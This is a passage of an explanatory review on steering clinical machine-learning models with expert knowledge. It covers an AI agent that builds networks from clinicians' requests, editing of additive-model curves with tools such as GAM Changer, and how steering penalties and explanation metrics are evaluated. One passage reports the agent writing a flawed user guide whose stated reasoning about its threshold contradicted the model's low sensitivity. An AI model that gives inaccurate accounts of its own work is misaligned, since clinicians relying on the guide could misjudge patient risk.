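In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct arrangement, in which a clinician describes a task in ordinary language and an agent builds a neural network for it. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, first turns the request into a specification that the clinician can check. It then makes up to 30 changes to the code, one at a time, and keeps each change only if it improves a chosen score on validation images. The agent never sees the test images. The code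 is public.

Keeping any change that raises the validation score favours shortcuts. In one task, the network had to recognise pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air in the chest. A clinician pointed out that doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a network could learn to look for drains. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need to be detected.

The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent proposed training a second network on a small public dataset to detect drains, and the clinician agreed. The agent then balanced the training images across the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. It also added a penalty that discouraged the main network from encoding whether a drain was present. The baseline is a network built without the clinician's guidance on drains.

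| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between prediction and drain, after adjustment | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false alarms on images with a drain | 40% | 19% |
| AUC without drains, SIIM-ACR images | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| AUC without drains, VinDr-CXR images | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| AUC without drains, images from Nagoya, Japan | 0.701 | 0.898 |

If drains had no influence, about 16% of false alarms would fall on images with a drain, so the remaining excess over that share is small. The gains on images from other sources are stronger evidence than the lower correlation, because they show that the network became better at recognising untreated patients. The AUC on images without drains rose in all five groups of test images.

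This comparison tests an expert's contribution better than HACHI's rounds do, because the two networks differ mainly in whether the agent received the clinician's guidance. But it covers only one clinician and one shortcut. The problem was also already known, since a public dataset of drain labels existed. An agent told to look for shortcuts before training might have found this one without the clinician. Zhao and colleagues suggest using agents this way because some shortcuts are hard even for experienced clinicians to spot.

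The agent also corrected clinicians. When one asked for a model to outline the pelvic bones, it pointed out that the data had labels only for the heads of the thigh bones, and the clinician narrowed the task. But the agent's own advice needed checking. In a user guide for the pneumothorax model, it wrote that the default threshold favours specificity (few false alarms) because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm. The greater harm of a missed case is a reason to favour sensitivity, and at this threshold the model finds only about 60% of cases. All six clinicians who tried the system agreed that the agent had understood their goals, but three wanted extensive external testing before anyone used such models with patients.

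## Editing the curves of a trained additive model

A clinician who changes the training data finds out only after a refit how the predictions have changed. In a generalised additive model, the clinician can change the fitted model itself. Like the pneumonia model, it adds up a constant and one curve for each variable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, and the link function g sets the scale, which is log odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Because the model only adds the curves, changing f₁ shifts each patient's log odds by exactly the change in f₁ at that patient's value of x₁ and leaves the other curves as they were.

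Suppose the model's constant is −2.5, and a patient's age, blood urea (a marker of kidney function) and breathing rate add 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The log odds are −1.0, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.0), or 26.9%. If an editor lowers the blood urea curve by 0.5 at this patient's value, the log odds fall to −1.5 and the risk falls to 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18.2%.

The edit multiplies the odds by e^−0.5, or 0.61, for every patient in the edited range, but their risks fall by different amounts. The risk falls from 4.7% to 2.9% for a patient who starts at log odds of −3, and from 73.1% to 62.2% for one who starts at +1.

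### Two ways to learn the curves

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from boosted trees. The free software package InterpretML, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced, fits one in four steps:

1. Software divides each continuous variable into bins.
2. It fits a small tree that uses only the first variable, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve.
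3. It fits the next tree to the remaining errors, using only the second variable, and continues through the variables in rotation for many rounds.
4. It can then add terms for pairs of variables.

InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes each finished curve as a lookup table. The table holds one score per bin, so editing a curve means changing some of its scores.

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replace the trees with one small neural network per variable and train all the networks together by gradient descent. Because each network receives only one variable, software can still plot its output as a curve. Standard networks tend to smooth over sharp jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues offer a unit that can learn them. They also centre each curve so that its average score over the training patients is zero, which lets a developer remove a curve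 without shifting the average score. Their code is public.

Jumps matter to an editor because they often mark where doctors start a treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues found a jump at a systolic blood pressure of 80 mmHg in the pneumonia data (*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, 2025).

### An edit in GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a public tool for editing EBMs in a web browser. They used it on a model fitted to the pneumonia records, in which the predicted risk of death jumps between the ages of 86 and 87. A machine learning researcher operated the tool and discussed each change with a physician on a video call. An edit has four steps:

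1. The editor draws a box around part of the curve, here ages 81 to 87.
2. The editor chooses a change. The tool can draw a straight line between the ends of the selection, give every selected bin the score at one end, make the selection rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. Here the researchers chose the straight line.
3. The tool recalculates accuracy for all loaded patients, for those in the selection, or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists the variables on which the affected patients differ most from the rest.
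4. The editor writes down the reason. The tool stores it with the time and a copy of the model, so that anyone can later undo the edit.

If the curve were flat at 0.25 up to age 86 and then jumped to 0.45 at 87, the straight line would raise an 84-year-old's score to 0.35. The researchers wanted this effect because they feared that patients aged 81 to 86 would miss care they needed.

Wang and colleagues put the original jump at 4.89%, but no single percentage can apply to every patient, because the effect of a jump in log odds on risk depends on the patient's starting risk. A rise of 4.89 percentage points requires a jump of 0.20 in log odds for a patient at 50% risk and 0.45 for a patient at 10%.

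They also edited the same curve past the age of 100, where predicted risk fell to the level of patients 30 years younger. They raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 loaded patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Even 28 new errors would have lowered it by only 0.0056, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how an edit affects a small group. The affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

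In *GAM CHANGER*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) describe an edit that raised the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. In a centred curve, patients without asthma score slightly above zero, so asthma still looks very slightly protective. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and accept that the right score may be higher.

The tool for making a curve monotonic changes the curve as little as possible. If the curve should rise but two neighbouring bins score 0.3 (100 patients) and 0.1 (50 patients), both get the average weighted by patient count, 0.23. InterpretML can do the same with one line of code, as its *Interpretable Classification* demonstrates on an age curve.

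Choosing an editing tool can be a clinical decision. A physician on Wang's team edited a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was fitted to data from 26,564 children, and its predicted risk fluctuated as breathing rate rose above normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Many children in that range have asthma or another lung condition but not sepsis, so the physician made the curve monotonic and kept the plateau.

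### What data scientists did with the tool

Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer for about an hour each on a model of loan repayment. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all already built additive models at work. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool an average of 7.00 for enjoyment, 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding. All had seen implausible patterns in their own models, and most had dealt with them by changing the variables and retraining.

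Participants disagreed about when to edit. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as the ratio of debt to income went from 0% to 3%. Five participants found this reasonable, since people with no debt may have little experience with credit. Two of the five raised the score for low debt anyway, one of them because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another wanted to ask finance experts first.

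The researchers recruited participants through InterpretML's discussion board, which probably attracted people who already liked such models. The study did not measure whether the edits improved predictions, and no one took part as a clinician.

### Doctors remove 18 terms from a readmission model

In a larger clinical test, doctors only chose whether to keep or delete each term. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, fitted an EBM to 15,589 intensive care stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany. In 5.7% of the stays, the patient died or returned to intensive care within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected 80 curves and five pairwise terms in four hours. They found problems in 33 and removed 18. The code is public.

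The removed terms included all five curves for a blood-clotting test, because the inspection revealed that the hospital had changed its method of measuring clotting in 2019. They also included every pairwise term, since the physicians could not work out what these implied for patients.

| Model | Area under precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| With five pairwise terms added | 0.113 | 0.646 |
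| After the physicians removed 18 terms | 0.119 | 0.680 |

Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the better performance on held-out patients to the inspection. But the AUC only returned to its level before the pairwise terms were added, so deleting those five terms may explain the whole gain. The differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated fits.

The physicians found it hard to decide which terms to remove, because most curves looked odd somewhere. They tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and to trust the model more when a curve was hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different terms.

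### When another curve carries the same error

Editing one curve does not change the others, which is a disadvantage when two variables carry the same error. Suppose the records also list inhaler use, and the patients who use inhalers are exactly those with asthma. If the two variables together lower the log odds by 0.4, training can divide this effect between their curves in any way without changing a prediction, so the result of editing one curve depends on the division. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the general case. If a function of one variable nearly equals a sum of functions of other variables, software can add that function to the first variable's curve and subtract each term of the sum from the corresponding curve with little change in the predictions.

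| Asthma score | Inhaler score | Total before the edit | Total after setting asthma to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

EBMs tend towards the middle row because their training cycles through the variables in turn. In *Monotone models*, a discussion on InterpretML's public code site, Garve fitted an EBM to data with one column duplicated, and the two identical columns each received half the importance. With such a split, deleting the asthma score would remove only half of the error.

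A monotonic constraint during training could give a worse result. Caruana explains in the same discussion that if only one of two copies is constrained, training undoes the constraint through the other. The bottom row shows this case, in which the asthma curve looks harmless but the full error remains. InterpretML's developers therefore almost always recommend editing after training, although their software now offers both. Garve preferred constraints during training, and Caruana agrees that they work best when every variable needs one. The developers also warn that a monotonic curve does not guarantee monotonic predictions if the variable also appears in a pairwise term.

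Partial overlap between variables, which is more common in real data than exact copies, is enough to cause problems. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends directly on three of seven variables. When they replaced one of the three with a variable that largely determines it, the error of a neural additive model rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as the error varied between runs.

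*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds a penalty for correlation between curves during training. When two variables are identical, the penalty tends to put their whole effect in one of them, so a single edit can remove it. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty removed the linear correlation between two curves but left them related in other ways.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) instead describes software that adjusts all the curves when a user requests a shape for one of them. The software looks for a model that comes close to the request and still fits the data well. In the paper's examples on diabetes and intensive care data, the other curves changed only slightly. This method suits cases of underspecification, where different models fit the data about equally well. It may not correct the asthma error,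 because a model may have to keep that error to fit the records well.

### Calibration and the test data

An edit that contradicts the records also makes the model miscalibrated on them. In the earlier example of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 99 of the 900 without asthma died, as did 5 of the 100 with it. If an editor gives patients with asthma the same 11% risk as the others, the model predicts 110 deaths, but only 104 occurred.

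A developer might respond by lowering the constant β₀ until the total number of predicted deaths is right. Every patient would then get a risk of 10.4%, which is too low for the 900 patients whose predictions were correct before the edit. The editor intended the surplus of six predicted deaths, because the 11% is meant to describe patients with asthma who do *not* get special care.

For the same reason, the accuracy figures in GAM Changer cannot show whether such an edit is right. In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues found that the odds of death were over 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. Correcting any of these effects would lower accuracy on those records, as would many mistaken edits.

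Newer records from the same hospital may contain the same pattern. Lengerich and colleagues compared three sets of intensive care records that one hospital system collected over three decades. In all three, the risk of death fell once blood sodium passed 150 milliequivalents per litre, although without treatment, higher levels are more dangerous.

Treatment records can provide some independent evidence. In the newest set, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, had a higher risk than those with severely raised creatinine. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and 6 milligrams per decilitre, which suggests that treatment explains the lower risk at the top of the range. This supports raising that end of the curve but doesn't establish by how much.

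### Edits and retraining

GAM Changer saves edits in a separate file, and *gam changer adult.ipynb* shows how to apply them to a copy of the trained model. If a hospital later retrains the model on new records, the software learns every curve from scratch, so the asthma error returns unless someone repeats the edit.

Copying the old scores into the new model is risky because the correct curve may have changed. Lengerich and colleagues found that high blood urea raised the risk of death much less in the 2010s than in the early 2000s. The written reason for an edit is more useful here than the edited scores, since a clinician can check whether the reason still applies.

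Deleting a variable is easier to repeat than reshaping its curve. Hegselmann and colleagues kept their shortened list of variables when they tested the method on records from Boston, but they retrained the model and do not describe a second inspection. The resulting AUC of 0.760 therefore does not measure the performance of the curves the physicians had approved.

### Why an ordinary network cannot be edited this way

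An ordinary neural network has no separate asthma curve. Its later layers combine asthma with the other inputs, so changing a weight to correct the effect of asthma also changes the response to other variables. The network's asthma effect can also differ between patients, so adding 0.2 to the log odds for every patient with asthma would be too much for some and too little for others.

Another option is distillation, which here means training an additive model to reproduce the network's predictions and then editing the copy. The copy loses any effect that depends on a combination of variables, unless it has a term for that combination. Suppose a network gives these log odds to four equally large groups of patients:

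| Patient has | Network | Best additive copy | Risk, network | Risk, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fever nor low blood pressure | −3 | −3.5 | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Only one of the two | −2 | −1.5 | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Both | +1 | +0.5 | 73.1% | 62.2% |

The copy underestimates the risk of the sickest patients. A pairwise term would fix this example but could not capture an effect that depends on three or more variables. For images, a separate curve for each pixel would mean nothing to a clinician.

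Agarwal and colleagues did not test distillation, but their results indicate how much accuracy can be lost by making a model additive. In predicting deaths in intensive care, neural additive models scored 0.830, EBMs 0.835 and unrestricted networks 0.832 (higher is better). On California house prices, the additive networks' typical error was 14% higher than that of unrestricted networks. One likely reason is that a location's value depends on latitude and longitude together. Where an additive model performs as well as a network, a hospital can train it directly on the outcomes instead of distilling a network.

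### Clinical use so far

Health researchers still use EBMs. In 2026, *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* included them in a study of deaths in Ontario, and *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* used one in perinatal mental health care for Aboriginal women.

Evidence that edited models have been used in patient care is much harder to find. In 2022, Wang and colleagues planned to adapt their edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance over time, but they appear to have published no results. In November 2025, Lengerich and colleagues, including two members of the GAM Changer team, still listed editing as an advantage of additive models but reported no edited model in use.

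## Measuring whether steering changed the model as intended

A clinician who edits a curve can see exactly what changed, but a network trained under a penalty has no such curve, so developers must test whether it still relies on the pattern the expert rejected. The usual test is accuracy on held-out cases, which can be higher for a network that still relies on that pattern. Suppose a network must sort images into ten classes, and a coloured patch in the corner matches the class in 95% of them. A network that uses only the patch scores 95% on held-out images with the same patches, while one that ignores the patch and recognises the object might score 80%. Steering that turned the first network into the second would therefore lower held-out accuracy by 15 points. But if a new camera produced patches that matched the class only by chance, the first network would fall to 10% and the second would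 stay at 80%.

### Four measurements

The most direct measurement is the model's accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome. Researchers can create such data by assigning patches at random, or look for a hospital where the pattern is absent. Few hospitals have such data for the asthma error.

Reliance measures which evidence the network uses. Dembinsky and colleagues test a network on images that show only the object and on images that show only the shortcut, and calculate

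Φ = A_FG − A_SC

where A_FG is accuracy on the object (foreground) and A_SC is accuracy on the shortcut. A negative Φ means that the shortcut alone gives better predictions than the object alone. With a table of patient records, developers can instead switch the asthma entry between 0 and 1 and see how far each prediction moves.

Plausibility is an explanation's agreement with human expectation. One measure is Importance Mass, the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region an expert marked as relevant:

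IM = Σ_{i in region} |ξᵢ| / Σᵢ |ξᵢ|

where ξᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* looks at the rejected region instead. Its wrong-reason score is

WR = Σᵢ bᵢMᵢ / Σᵢ Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is 1 for pixels in the rejected region, and bᵢ is 1 where the attribution exceeds a threshold. A score of 0 means that no pixel in the rejected region exceeds the threshold.

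Fidelity is an explanation's agreement with what the model does. Nobody can observe a network's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions. Dembinsky and colleagues use the Decaying Degradation Score. Software blanks out an image in n steps, once starting with the pixels that have the highest attributions and once starting with the lowest:

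DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Lᵢ is 1 if the predicted class is unchanged after i steps of removing the least relevant pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way, but for removing the most relevant pixels first. Suppose there are four steps. If removing the most relevant pixels changes the prediction at the first step, and removing the least relevant changes it only at the last, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. Reversing the pixel ranking gives −1.55.

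An explanation can have high fidelity even when the network uses the wrong evidence. For example, if a network relies on a patch, a heat map that highlights the patch has high fidelity but low plausibility.

### Four training terms and three shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues applied all four measurements to the same networks. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs, and the networks had to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. There were two test sets of 5,000 images each, one with the same shortcut and one in which the shortcut matched the class only by chance. The networks were ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and a vision transformer, a newer design already trained on other photographs.

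The researchers added one term at a time to the cross-entropy, with weight λ. The four terms come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022).

| Added term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Trains the network to classify a copy of the image that shows only the object |
| Uncertainty | Trains the network to give every class the same probability when the object is covered |
| Invariance | Penalises the share of the attribution that falls outside the object |
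| Alignment | Penalises differences between the attribution map and the outline of the object |

Without steering, stronger shortcuts raised accuracy on test images with the same shortcut and lowered it on images with random shortcuts. Sufficiency helped most, raising average accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points. Invariance and Alignment raised it by 1.6 points at most, but they increased Importance Mass by up to 14 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped. The vision transformer showed the same pattern but had less room to improve because it did better without steering.

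Sufficiency worked best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which software removes when it isolates the object. A colour cast also covers the object, so that shortcut remains after the object is isolated. None of the terms helped noticeably when the training images had no shortcut. When steering did help, accuracy on images with the original shortcut often fell, as the example of the two networks would suggest.

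The reliance test favours Sufficiency because both use images of objects on a plain background, so some of the rise in A_FG may come from training on such images. The gains on complete images with random shortcuts do not have this problem.

The study may also underrate penalties on attributions. Invariance penalises the *share* of attribution outside the object, whereas Ross and colleagues' original loss penalises the size of the gradients there. If the object and the patch have equal total attributions, tripling the object's attribution lowers the share outside it from a half to a quarter but leaves the network just as sensitive to the patch. The Invariance term was also up to a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, and λ never exceeded 1. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small values of λ already changed the attributions and larger ones added little, but this does not show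 that larger values would also have added little to the change in the network's behaviour.

### Better behaviour with less faithful explanations

When the background matched the class in 95% of the training images, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on random backgrounds and more reliant on the object, but the fidelity score fell for all six attribution methods tested. Combining the four terms also made networks trained with the 95% patch more accurate on random patches and shifted both their reliance and the heat maps to the object, but fidelity again fell.

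Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that steering changed the explanation more than it changed the network. Suppose the patch accounts for 90% of a network's sensitivity and receives 90% of the attribution in the heat map. If steering lowers the sensitivity to 40% and the attribution to 10%, the network has improved and its heat map is more plausible. But the heat map, which was accurate before steering, now understates the patch's influence by 30 percentage points.

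A heat map's fidelity score may also depend on how much of the image the network relies on. When a prediction depends on one small patch, blanking out a few pixels can change it, so an accurate heat map easily gets a high score. A network that recognises a whole item of clothing may keep its prediction after losing the same number of pixels, so an accurate heat map may score lower. Lower fidelity after steering is therefore a reason to distrust the new heat maps, but not evidence that steering failed.

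### Choosing the steering weight

Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks with five values of λ. Their main results use the value with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test images, although an appendix describes tuning λ on the validation set. If they did use the test images, the reported gains are somewhat too large. If λ had no effect and results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five values would still appear to gain about 1.2 points on average. Averaging over many shortcuts would not remove this bias, because the researchers would have picked the best value each time. With that much variation, the bias could account for most of the 1.6-point gain from attribution penalties, but it would less easily explain the 4.8-point gain from Sufficiency.

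A hospital may have only ordinary validation data, on which a model can score well by using the shortcut. The published gains therefore show what steering can achieve when developers already have a small set of data in which the shortcut fails. They could also use such data to detect the shortcut without a heat map.

The choice of λ also affects how the measurements compare. When the researchers chose λ for plausibility instead of accuracy, the plausibility gains became more consistent, and Invariance and Alignment still ranked highest. Choosing λ to improve one measurement did not reliably improve the others.

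### Earlier evidence from chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found that better heat maps and better predictions do not always occur together. One of their tasks was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. The shortcut was which collection an X-ray came from, since 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection in training and 90% came from the other in testing. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back.

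The table gives the AUC on test images with the reversed shortcut. Overlap is the area shared by the expert's region and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover together. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the code is public.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
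| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a penalty on the gradient of the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff, which makes the network's internal activations similar with and without the surroundings | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Images with scrambled surroundings only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the pneumonia task, GradMask gave the most plausible heat maps but predicted no better than chance. ActDiff gave the best predictions, but its heat maps overlapped less with the expert's region than the unsteered network's did. In the heart task, scrambling everything outside the expert's region gave the highest AUC and left the overlap about the same.

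Steering could also worsen performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When both collections had the same share of patients with enlarged hearts, the unsteered network reached 0.93 and ActDiff only 0.63. As in the later study, these methods benefited from unusual validation data, in which the shortcut was reversed just as in the test data.

Viviano and colleagues concluded that heat maps are an unreliable way to diagnose a shortcut. But they did not measure how much the network relied on the shortcut or how faithfully the maps showed what it used, so either the maps could be wrong or the marked regions could fail to exclude the shortcut. The direction of the X-ray beam changes how the lungs look, so a network could use the shortcut entirely inside the marked region. Dembinsky and colleagues later removed most of this ambiguity for patches and backgrounds, where they knew which pixels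 belonged to the object, and still found that the plausibility of the maps diverged from the network's behaviour.

### Scoring a network with the explanation it trained on

A penalty on one kind of attribution may change little else. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty for ignoring words that people had marked. The penalty was applied to the attention weights in the model's last layer, which set how much that layer draws on each word. It raised the weights' agreement with the human marks from 35.6 to 78.6 out of a perfect 100. Agreement barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when measured with DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers.

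Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model continued to use unmarked words in its lower layers, where the penalty did not apply. When they required a measure combining attention from every layer to agree closely with the marked words, the DecompX score rose from 58.5 to 76.9, but performance on restaurant and business reviews fell from 94.4 to 92.4. The ordinary penalty had slightly improved performance on these unfamiliar reviews, so greater reliance on the marked words probably did not cause the drop. Their code is public.

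In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, the results also depend on the attribution method. On Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty lowered the wrong-reason score from 23% to 0% when the score was calculated from input gradients. For the same networks, the score calculated with LIME fell from 60% to 32%. The paper's code is also public.

On the skin lesion images, a penalty on Grad-CAM heat maps lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35% to 1%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The researchers took this as evidence that steering can improve a model's explanations without raising accuracy. Later findings make the lower score weaker evidence that the model changed, because training could also lower it by hiding the shortcut from Grad-CAM. The model probably did change somewhat, since the LIME score also fell, from 64% to 35%, and the penalty did not use LIME. Studies should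 therefore score plausibility with at least one method that was not used in training.

### What VisFIS found

Ying and colleagues studied visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about an image. Networks often base their answers on the wording of the question, for example by giving the most common answer to questions that begin with "What colour". The researchers built a shifted test set, with a different mix of question types from the training set. The table shows accuracy on computer-generated scenes, for which the relevant objects are known exactly.

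| Training | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Random parts of the image hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% |
| All four terms, correct marks | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| All four terms, random marks | 69.7% | 33.3% |

Random marks made the network worse than no steering, so the choice of marks mattered. Hiding random parts of the image, which needs no expert, gave about a third of the gain from expert marks.

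Alignment alone raised accuracy on the shifted test by 4.8 points and Sufficiency alone raised it by 4.1, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues later found Sufficiency clearly better. The difference between the tasks may explain this. In question answering, the shortcut was in the wording, so drawing the network's attention to the right object gave it an alternative to the shortcut. The shortcut in the later study was in the image and competed directly with the object. The combined terms were also less effective in that study, and often reduced accuracy more on images with the original shortcut.

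Ying and colleagues also examined when plausibility indicates a correct answer. Among the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human marks best and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them least. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. These results support using heat maps to flag doubtful predictions, provided that someone has checked that the maps are faithful. They do not show that training for plausibility improves predictions, and the network with all four terms had a lower average plausibility than the unsteered one (22.7 compared with 28.8).

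Training on a measurement can also make it uninformative. The Uncertainty term reduced the network's average confidence from 55% to 4% when only irrelevant objects were visible, but raised accuracy on the shifted test by only 1.5 points. Across many networks, accuracy on the shifted test had a correlation of 0.02 with that confidence and 0.86 with accuracy on the ordinary test. Adding the other measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. Ordinary accuracy ranked the networks well in this case, but it did not indicate that the unsteered network's accuracy would drop from 71% to 37% on the shifted test. The code is public.

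### Simulated and real experts

Most of these studies simulate the expert. The software that inserted a patch can mark it in every image automatically and without error. A real expert first has to notice the shortcut, then mark it, and may stop after a few dozen cases.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* tested the effect of imperfect marks, again without human participants. For most methods, marking half of each grey square in Decoy MNIST worked almost as well as marking all of it. The exceptions were the Grad-CAM penalty, which raised accuracy by 9.5 points instead of 18.5, and counterexamples, which raised it by 7 points instead of 20 because half of the square remained in the new images. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images. The results are encouraging for experts who mark carelessly, but half of a square still shows its shade, and a simulated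 expert never marks the wrong object or misses the shortcut entirely.

Ying and colleagues' results suggest that real marks help less. On one set of photographs, the marks came from people who had uncovered the parts of a blurred image they needed to answer the question. There, the full method beat the best version without marks by 1.9 points on the shifted test, compared with 4.7 points on the computer-generated scenes. The human marks may not account for the whole difference, because photographs are also harder and that set had fewer than half as many training questions.

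### Controls for a steering study

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, showed why a study needs to include deliberately useless feedback. They retested HINT, a method that rewards a network for relying on the image regions that people marked. HINT raised accuracy on a shifted test from 40.1% to 48.2%. Accuracy was almost the same when they inverted the marks to reward reliance on irrelevant regions (48.0%) and when they used random marks (48.1%).

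The benefit came from fitting the training data less closely, which weakened the learned link between wording and answers. Training accuracy fell from 84% to about 72–74%. Shrestha and colleagues, whose code is public, obtained 48.9% without any marks by pushing the score of every possible answer towards zero on 1% of the training questions.

Contextual decomposition did badly on a similar check. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, correct marks raised the accuracy of a model trained with this method on Decoy MNIST by 18.2 points, but marks on a rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the grey square raised it by 17.8. With the penalty based on influence functions, the same irrelevant marks lowered accuracy by 22 points.

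A method can also fail this control because the "correct" marks are inaccurate. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found that one common procedure marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 matched the question by meaning. It argues that such errors in both training and testing hide part of the benefit of steering.

The unsteered network also needs the same amount of tuning as the steered one. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ for each term, but the baseline had no such setting. A fairer comparison would tune the baseline over five strengths of an ordinary weight penalty, using the same data to choose among them. They also do not report results for Sufficiency with random regions, which would show how much of its gain comes from training on partly hidden images.

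Steering should be compared with other uses of an expert's time. *ER-Test* (2022) timed 178 crowd workers on film reviews. Labelling a review took an average of 141 seconds, highlighting the words that supported a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. It then estimated what each activity could add to a set of 1,000 labelled reviews in the same amount of time. On average, half an hour of highlighting (16 reviews) gave about the same performance on new types of review as 24 hours of labelling (615 reviews).

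An effect this large from 16 reviews deserves suspicion, particularly with only three training runs per condition. A stricter test required the model to classify both a review and slightly altered versions of it correctly. The starting model scored 72% on this test, with a standard deviation of 7 points between runs. After 48 hours, the score was 77% with labelling and 73% with highlighting. In the asthma case, however, more labels from the same hospitals would not remove the error.

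### Understanding, trust and effort

Studies with users often measure the users' understanding, trust and effort rather than the model itself. To test understanding, researchers can ask users which variables the model relies on or what it will predict for a new patient. They measure trust with questionnaires or by how often users follow the model's advice. They measure effort by time, number of corrections or ratings of how demanding the task was. Teso and colleagues treat understanding and control as the main benefits of interactive explanations, and recommend letting users easily undo a change and see its effect.

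None of these measures shows that a model improved. A doctor who correctly predicts that the pneumonia model will give asthmatic patients a low risk understands the model well, but the model is still wrong. Trust can rise because people enjoy having control or, as Teso and colleagues note, because they can watch the model change. Among the 74 health workers who edited a diabetes dataset, for instance, trust rose slightly whether they made the changes themselves or left them to software. Counting separately how often users follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice is more informative, though it evaluates the user and the model together. Low effort doesn't show improvement either, since a correction that has no effect on the model takes no longer to enter than one that works.

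## When the expert's knowledge is wrong or disputed

Tests of steering can show that a model now follows the expert's guidance, but this improves the model only if the expert was right. A correction can do harm for four reasons, which need different remedies.

The expert may hold a false belief. In the 1980s, many cardiologists expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack. But in the randomised Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. A constraint based on the cardiologists' earlier belief would have made a risk model treat the drugs as protective.

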